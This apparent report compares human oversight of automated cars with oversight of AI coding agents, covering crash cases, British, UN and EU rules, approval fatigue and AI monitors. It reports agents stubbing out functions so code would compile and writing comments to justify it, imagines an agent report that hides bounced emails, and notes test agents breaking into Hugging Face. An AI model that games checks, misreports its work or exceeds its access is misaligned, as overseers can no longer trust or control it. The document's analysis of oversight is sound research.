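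### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is usually measured from the car's request until the person steers or brakes. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

Many of those studies tested emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The median response took about 4.5 seconds for drivers who were monitoring the system and 6 seconds for those reading a magazine, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds.

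At 70 mph, the British motorway limit, a car travels 31.3 metres every second.

| Takeover | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the pooled studies | 2.7 seconds | 85 metres |
| Median when monitoring, no emergency | 4.5 seconds | 141 metres |
| Median when reading, no emergency | 6 seconds | 188 metres |
| Slowest response, no emergency | 26 seconds | 814 metres |

A Level 3 car stays in control until the person takes over, but these distances show how far ahead it must detect a problem. To stop for a stationary lorry, the driver then needs about another 75 metres, according to Britain's Highway Code. The total for a driver who was reading is 263 metres. The long-range radar on the Uber test car described below reached 180 metres. Newer sensors may reach further, but not around a bend. A Level 3 car therefore has to brake by itself for sudden hazards and can safely leave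 to the person only what it can predict well in advance, such as the end of a motorway.

Someone who has taken over from an automated system may still drive badly for a while. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use adds to the concern, since people who rarely drive will have had little recent practice.

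The United Nations' 2020 rules for automated lane-keeping, which cover a Level 3 system, normally give the person at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers in these experiments, but not for the slowest.

### Tempe: a test driver who looked away

Uber was developing a car that could follow mapped routes without a driver, but its test cars carried an employee to watch the road and intervene. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide legal liability, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

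| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator, Rafaela Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an imminent collision but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
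| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The car is travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and for almost 11 of those minutes (34%) she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

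The car's alarm sounded too late to help her, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

The investigators also criticised the design. Uber's software discarded the record of an object's earlier movements each time it changed the classification, so it could not determine that Herzberg was crossing the road. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians. Uber delayed emergency braking for a second so that the car would not react violently to false alarms. If braking within the car's limit could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

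Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran this test itself and assumed ideal sensors, but the British research centre Thatcham repeated the situation on a closed course and found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

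Uber also made it harder for operators to stay attentive. About five months before the crash, it went from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to test more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division at the time. "Automation complacency", the NTSB's term for inadequate monitoring by people who supervise an automated system, becomes more likely as the system works better. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of such complacency.

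Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The county's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a March 2019 letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why. She returned the case to the first county and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

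Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But the NTSB found that before the drive she had put her own phone at the bottom of the centre console, where the video shows her looking. She was not watching the road on either account, and the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

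Uber's rules required operators to watch the road throughout, with their hands close to the wheel and a foot above the brake. Vasquez therefore had the task of a Level 2 driver, although a law journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, describes the car as Level 3 and raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. She had to stay alert through a long and mostly uneventful drive, on a route she had already completed 73 times in automated mode, rather than respond to an alarm in a fifth of a second.

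### Benavides v. Tesla: 67% and 33%

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph with Autopilot on. He had bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend.

Tesla had sometimes succeeded in earlier Autopilot lawsuits by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in the first trial over a fatal crash had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not liable. The Benavides case was the first in which the victim was outside the car and had never agreed to use Autopilot.

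The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to make sure they were paying attention and exaggerated what it could do. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. Tesla replied that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective, so McGee's conduct alone was not enough to have the main claims dismissed.

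In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, making Tesla's share more than $42 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. It did not have to explain its percentages in detail, but they are consistent with the view that McGee caused the crash by looking away, and that Tesla made this more likely by selling a system that encouraged him to trust it and did not stop him from using it there.

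In a decision published in February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free enterprise, supports Tesla in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), arguing that the company did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

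Punitive damages, which make up more than 80% of the award, depend on that argument. However, the jury's percentages divided responsibility for the harm, while punitive damages concern how badly a defendant behaved. A company with a minority share of the responsibility could still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, though the appeal court may decide that Tesla's conduct was not that bad.

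*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in September the plaintiffs defended the verdict, saying the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that on 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness. The division of responsibility may therefore change.

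### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish explained the moral crumple zone in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples were the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although automated systems had given the operators a confusing picture of what was happening.

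The idea combines two claims, that the person had limited control and that they took more of the blame than this control justified. In Tempe, the second claim is easier to support. Vasquez was convicted of a crime, while Uber was never charged, although the NTSB criticised its decisions at length. The company settled with Herzberg's family, but the settlement involved no public finding of guilt.

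The claim about control is only partly true. Vasquez had a working brake and a clear view, and the NTSB's estimate suggests she could have prevented the crash if she had been watching. Unlike the operators in Elish's examples, she was not misled by her instruments. But she did not control how many people were in the car, whether the Volvo's emergency braking was on or whether the software would alert her in time. She also had limited control over her attention after half an hour of monitoring, although streaming a television show is much more than letting one's mind wander.

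Vasquez could probably have prevented the Tempe crash, but the 18 phone violations suggest that a company cannot expect hundreds of operators to stay alert shift after shift. Both points concern control. A criminal court tries the individual, so it concentrates on the first. It can consider Uber's conduct in sentencing, as Vasquez's lawyer asked, but it cannot find an uncharged company partly guilty.

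McGee fits the idea less well. He was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which would have been dangerous in any car, and the jury held Tesla partly responsible as well. Tesla had argued that he alone was to blame. If the jury had agreed while accepting that Autopilot contributed to his inattention, the result would have been close to a moral crumple zone. The civil trial had an advantage over the criminal case in Tempe because it could divide responsibility between driver and maker.

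### Britain's user-in-charge

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* changes what the law expects of the person in the car. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or the road to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only because somebody is watching therefore does not qualify.

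The government decides which vehicles to authorise. The Act requires it to adopt safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. Each authorisation must also specify how the self-driving feature switches on and off, and the places and circumstances it covers.

Some authorised cars will need a "user-in-charge". Section 46 of the Act defines this as a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while a self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge is immune from criminal prosecution for how the car drives, so they are not guilty of an offence if it jumps a red light. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer generally compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, which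 could be the manufacturer.

Apart from the immunity, section 49 of the Act treats a user-in-charge as the driver, so they are still responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity does not cover the "condition or qualifications of the driver", so a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence can still be committing an offence while the car drives itself.

The car may also issue a "transition demand", the Act's term for a request to take over within a set time. The immunity ends if the person has not taken control by then. A user-in-charge therefore does not have to watch the road but must stay able to respond.

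The user has some protection after taking over. Suppose a car requests a handover as it approaches a queue of traffic. The user takes the wheel in time but hits the last vehicle because the car had already come too close to stop. Under section 47 of the Act, the user commits no offence if the collision results from the situation the car created, unless driving below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances also contributed. Section 51 also protects someone who used the car relying on an authorisation that the government had since changed or withdrawn.

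The company that answers for the driving is the "authorised self-driving entity", which will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* notes that every authorised vehicle must have one and that the government must publish its name in a register. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw the authorisation. It is a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, and responsible managers can be liable too. Vehicles that need nobody in the driving seat, such as driverless taxis, must also have a licensed operator to oversee them.

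The Act also restricts marketing. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, companies may use certain designated terms only for authorised vehicles. A separate offence covers marketing likely to make people believe that an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. These rules address the kind of misunderstanding the plaintiffs alleged in the Benavides case, and they apply before any crash happens. Whether a name like "Autopilot" would break them depends on which terms ministers designate and what else the company tells buyers.

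Most of this is not yet available to drivers. Sections 46 to 51 did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and the official online text marks some provisions as "prospective". Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* describes the Act as light on detail and dependent on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless passenger services possible from spring 2026.

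### The UN rules of 2026

International rules are changing in a similar way. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since July 2022 an amendment has allowed an automated driving system that complies with national law to satisfy that requirement.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It has two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale, as in Europe. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. While the system is active, it must perform all the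 functions needed to drive the vehicle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The rules contain few fixed tests. A manufacturer must have a system for managing safety, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in use and report on them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the drafters relied on these measures more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

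Requiring a safety case is sensible because automated vehicles face too many combinations of traffic and weather for a fixed list of tests to cover. A manufacturer could train its software to pass every test on the list, and the software could still fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. But the value of a safety case depends on how well the authority examines it. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

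The new UN Regulation was not yet in force in November 2026, because countries have six months to object before it takes effect. Its rules cover the vehicle and its manufacturer, but each country still decides whom to prosecute after a crash. A car that meets the rules could therefore have a user-in-charge with immunity in Britain and a legally responsible driver elsewhere.

### Moving responsibility to the developer

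The best reason for Britain's choice is that people supervise automated driving badly, and worse as the system improves. The NTSB described research findings on this as consistent, and had already cited overreliance on automation in crashes involving Level 2 cars in 2016 and 2018. If a car is safe only with a vigilant driver, punishing drivers who lose concentration will not make other drivers much more vigilant.

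A developer can also correct a fault in every car at once. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's tracking history and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Vasquez's conviction may have made other test drivers more careful, but it could not have corrected the software.

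The Act would not have helped either driver in the two American cases, however. McGee was using driver assistance, which the government could not authorise as self-driving. Uber's car had an operator who was supposed to be monitoring the road, so it was not travelling "autonomously". Both people would still count as drivers under British law. Level 2 systems and test cars with safety drivers still depend on supervision that people find hard to sustain. For Level 2 cars, the Act helps mainly by restricting how they are marketed. Better driver monitoring would also help, as would software that will not start on unsuitable roads.

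Some critics may fear that nobody will be seriously punished when a self-driving car kills someone. A fine can look like a business expense, and a bereaved family may want to see a person held to account. But convicting whoever sat in the driving seat would be a poor substitute if the law did not require them to watch the road. The Act's offences for managers who mislead regulators partly address this concern. They do not cover a company that reports honestly but designs a bad system, though it would face regulatory penalties and possibly prosecution under general criminal law.

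Handover is the weakest point of the user-in-charge model. A developer that is responsible for the driving only until the person takes over has a reason to hand back control in difficult situations, when taking over is hardest. The protection after a handover and the requirement that the car drive safely on its own both limit this incentive. But courts would have to decide whether the car's position at the takeover or the driver's next actions caused a crash three seconds later. They will need the car's records, which the developer will usually hold.

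Regulators could reduce the problem by counting how often each model requests a takeover, how much time it gives and how many crashes follow within a minute. A minute would cover the 35 to 40 seconds drivers in Merat's simulator needed to steady their steering.

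## AI agents: approving actions and supervising at scale

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions with tools, such as running a program, searching files or sending an email. Unlike a moving car, an agent can usually wait while a person thinks, so its developer can make it pause before any action and ask for permission. Reviewing every action is difficult, though, because an agent may take hundreds in an afternoon and one person may have several agents working at once.

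### Where a person can step in

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The AI model reads the request and chooses an action, such as opening the file that handles payments. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the model outputs either a report that it has finished or a request for help. Nobody knows the sequence of actions in advance, because each one depends on the result of the one before.

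The programmer can influence the work at several stages:

- Before the agent starts, she sets its goal and its permissions. She might let it edit code but give it no access to customers' card details. She can also ask for a plan and reject it.
- During the work, she can approve each action before it happens, which puts her in the loop. Or she can let the agent act while she watches and interrupts if necessary, which puts her on the loop.
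- When the agent finishes, she can review the result before anyone uses it. Programmers usually do this through a "pull request", a proposed set of changes that a colleague can examine before merging it into the shared program.

Limiting an agent's permissions protects the shop even when nobody is watching, since an agent that can't reach the card details can't leak them. But this only works for dangers someone has foreseen. A final review can catch a faulty repair that nobody foresaw, but it comes too late if the agent has already emailed customers a mistaken apology. Requiring approval for each action could stop that email, provided the programmer reads the request before she approves it.

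### How often users refuse

The most detailed evidence on approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve commands and changes to files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

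Many users had also reduced how many approval requests they saw. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This is understandable, because users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to another Anthropic report, and may face hundreds of requests a day.

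People could approve 97% of requests and still be reading each one. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads them all and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. They may examine plans more carefully than single commands, but a plan also leaves more room for disagreement than a command to list the files in a folder.

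Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a planted permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

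The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout. The fall suggests that each additional request makes the next approval less careful.

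### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one than less experienced users do, but interrupt the agent more often.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
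| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in strategy as users gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

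A less favourable explanation is that people get tired of clicking and come to trust a tool that has usually worked. The rise in interruptions is only partial evidence against this, because many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

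The averages also don't show that the users who stopped approving actions were the ones who interrupted more. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Few people will watch an agent throughout its longest turns. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% exceeded 45 minutes at their peak in January 2026.

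The move to monitoring can still be reasonable. If manual approval stops only one dangerous command in seven, a user who replaces it with tighter permissions and a careful final review may well be safer. Dropping approval without replacing it only saves time, and it removes a check, though a weak one. Anthropic's figures don't show which users have done which. Researchers could learn much more by planting a dangerous action in sessions that run without approval and counting how many users interrupt in time.

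Agents also involve people by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Such questions help when the model detects its own uncertainty, but a model that is confidently wrong will continue without asking.

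Anthropic estimated that, outside Claude Code, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions its customers' agents took on very simple tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each step. Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, so the true figures may be higher.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

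In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. One engineer supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time for 11 days, as they translated an average of about 48,700 lines a day.

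SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, recommends reviewing no more than about 500 lines an hour, based on a study of programmers at Cisco. At their peak, the agents wrote that many lines every 23 seconds. At the recommended speed, each day's portion would take 97 hours to read, or a full working day for 12 people. The change Sumner finally merged added just over a million lines, which would take one person about 250 working days. A reviewer comparing a translation with its original might read faster, but not fast enough to keep up.

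Sumner therefore relied on other checks. Bun already had a large set of automated tests, which made between 1 million and 1.4 million checks on each of the platforms he lists. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without changes. The Rust compiler rejected code that broke its rules on memory. At least two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each change, seeing only the new code and not the reasoning behind it.

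Sumner concentrated on the process. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files before applying them to the other 1,445, and read the agents' output for signs of trouble. At one point the agents were replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders so that the code would compile, and writing long comments justifying the workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read a lot of the code himself. His approach is close to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement.

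By July the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. In one, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust leaves that kind of line, and the action inside it, out of the finished program. A tired human reviewer could easily have missed it too.

The project is good evidence that one person can direct far more work than they can read, at least under favourable conditions. Sumner had a working original to compare with and a thorough set of tests from before the agents started. A company that asks agents for a new program has neither. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. The count of 19 faults includes only those that people had noticed.

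### Twice the changes, fewer human reviews

Most companies still expect a colleague to review each code change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

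| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. Of these, the number that reviewers commented on rose from 39 to roughly 65, and the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

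Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and his colleagues do not go so far as to conclude that much of the lost human review had been unnecessary, or that AI reviewers had replaced it well. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if review before merging has become more lenient, and counting reversals does not capture security holes, outages or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged their use, so its gains are probably larger than average.

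Other evidence on how closely people review AI-assisted code is mixed. In 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review pull requests with traceable AI use than those without. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers thus seem to have less attention for all code, including what their colleagues write themselves. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from humans, although people merged them faster.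 More comments may mean that reviewers read the code carefully, or only that they found it confusing.

### The five abilities applied to an agent

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which most programming agents are not. Suppose instead that the retail chain with 400 applicants for store manager replaces its ranking tool with an agent that reads each application, emails applicants about missing details, books interviews and sends rejections. At 20 actions per applicant, the agent takes 8,000 actions.

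The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat this agent as high-risk, even if the retailer split its work between several linked agents. A law-firm summary on Mondaq explains that the category depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a general office agent not intended for recruitment is not high-risk when it goes on sale. But under Article 25 of the Act, an employer that gives such an agent a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then have to ensure that the agent met Article 14, though it would know much less than the developer about how the agent works.

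The first of the five abilities in Article 14(4), point (a), is to understand the system and monitor it well enough to detect faults. What an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions as well as its model, and the same instruction can lead to different steps on different days. If the recruiter spent ten seconds on each of the 8,000 actions, she would need about 22 hours. She needs alerts and a summary that lets her see, for example, whether the agent has rejected everyone with a two-column CV.

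Staying aware of automation bias, point (b), is harder when requests keep coming. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Asking the recruiter less often is more promising than adding an on-screen reminder, which the recruiter would soon click past too.

Point (c) requires her to interpret the output correctly. An agent's output includes everything it did, and its written report may leave things out. For example, it might write "I contacted all applicants with incomplete files" when three of the emails bounced. She needs a log recorded by ordinary software so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

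The power to override or reverse, point (d), works only while an action can still be undone. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took. For the retailer, these would include the actions that matter most. The recruiter can put an applicant back on the shortlist, but she can't unsend the rejection, and the applicant may have accepted another job. The agent should therefore wait for her approval before sending a rejection.

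Finally, point (e) calls for a way to halt the system in a safe state. If she stops the agent after 200 rejections, the other applicants may have interview slots that nobody has confirmed. A safe stop would also have to cancel scheduled emails, halt any other agents this one had given work to, and then show her what was left unfinished.

The wording of Article 14 can fit an agent, but it is much better suited to software that gives one recommendation at a time. The article refers to overseeing a system while it is in use, whereas much of the useful control over an agent comes earlier, when someone decides which tools it may have.

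### Singapore's framework

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, written specifically for agents, on 22 January 2026. It is a best-practice guide, so it creates no fines, as CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* explains. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, the framework covers four areas. Organisations should choose suitable tasks and limit agents' autonomy, tools and data from the start, make people meaningfully accountable, and put technical controls in place. The fourth area covers the responsibility of the people who use agents.

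Singapore's government expects human oversight to weaken as agents improve. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), warns that people tend to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. IMDA, the agency that wrote the framework, concludes that human-in-the-loop oversight must be adapted to address this. It asks organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, such as a high-stakes or irreversible one, and then to audit human oversight regularly to check that it remains effective.

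Checkpoints can save a great deal of attention. If a programmer's agent takes 400 actions in a day and 0.8% are irreversible, she has only about three to approve and can spend five minutes on each. Checkpoints help the retailer less, because high-stakes actions are common in recruitment. If the agent proposes to reject 360 of the 400 applicants, reviewing each rejection for five minutes would take 30 hours. The retailer has to provide those hours or accept that nobody will properly consider most rejections.

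Someone also has to recognise a danger beforehand to set a checkpoint for it. An agent could do damage through a long series of small changes, none of which looks important enough to need approval. Reviewing the plan at the start and the result at the end would catch some of this damage.

The recommendation to audit oversight goes further than Article 14, which does not expressly require anyone to measure whether oversight works. Under Singapore's advice, an approver would ideally have fewer decisions to make, and someone would check how well she made them. But organisations can ignore this advice without penalty, whereas the European duties will be binding once they apply.

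### Using AI to monitor AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person 583 hours, or about 73 working days.

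Only software can read that much in time to intervene. In Claude Code's "auto mode", which became the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, a separate AI check examines the agent's actions, lets those it judges safe go ahead and blocks risky ones. This moves the user from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising the agent ("on the loop"). If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

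Anthropic gave the check the same dangerous commands that it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The published totals imply these results:

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check stopped 89% of the commands and did as well late in a session as early on. The testers stopped six of the 116 it missed, so adding a typical human approver to the check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who had to judge only a few requests might have been more careful, but the experiment did not test that.

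Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and an AI model graded the harm. All these results come from Anthropic, which sells the product. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and had earlier written that auto mode did not replace careful human review of such changes.

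An AI monitor can share the weaknesses of the agent it monitors. Sumner's AI reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code. They were more independent because they weren't shown the reasoning behind the code, but anything false the model had learned about Rust in training would have affected both the writing and the review. Tests and fixed limits on permissions don't have this problem, because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

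It is unclear whether an AI monitor can satisfy the AI Act. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires that "natural persons" (human beings) be able to oversee a high-risk system. It also mentions interface tools and lets the provider build oversight measures into the system. The most natural reading is that people may use an AI monitor to help them oversee an agent, but the monitor can't be the overseer. No court has had to decide this because the duty does not apply yet.

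On that reading, the retailer would have a good case if the monitor read all 8,000 actions and passed 100 suspicious ones to a recruiter with the time to examine them and the authority to reverse them. It would have a poor case if the monitor blocked actions by itself and the recruiter saw only a weekly total, because she would have little chance of knowing when to press the stop button.

The provider could argue that the law requires oversight to be proportionate and to suit the system's autonomy, and that an automated check protects applicants better than a recruiter who approves everything. The evidence from Claude Code gives this argument some support, but only as a reason to add the check. Article 14 still requires people to be able to detect and address faults, and they would need some other way to detect faults in the monitor itself.

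Other rules put tighter limits on using AI in place of a human overseer. Before a deployer acts on a remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act generally requires two natural persons to confirm it, so an AI can't be one of them. A second AI that approves a loan refusal adds no human involvement, so the decision remains solely automated under the GDPR.

If the recruiter relies on a monitor, she also needs to know what it misses. Suppose the agent takes 100 harmful actions and the monitor flags 89 of them. The other 11 are among about 7,900 actions that it let through. If she reads 200 of those at random, she has about a one in four chance of finding any of the 11. She would learn much more with less work by planting 50 known bad actions and counting how many the monitor flags.

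## Which oversight arrangements work

Most rules on human oversight assume that a capable person with enough time and authority will catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and compared this assumption with the evidence. He argues that the promise of oversight can legitimise flawed systems.

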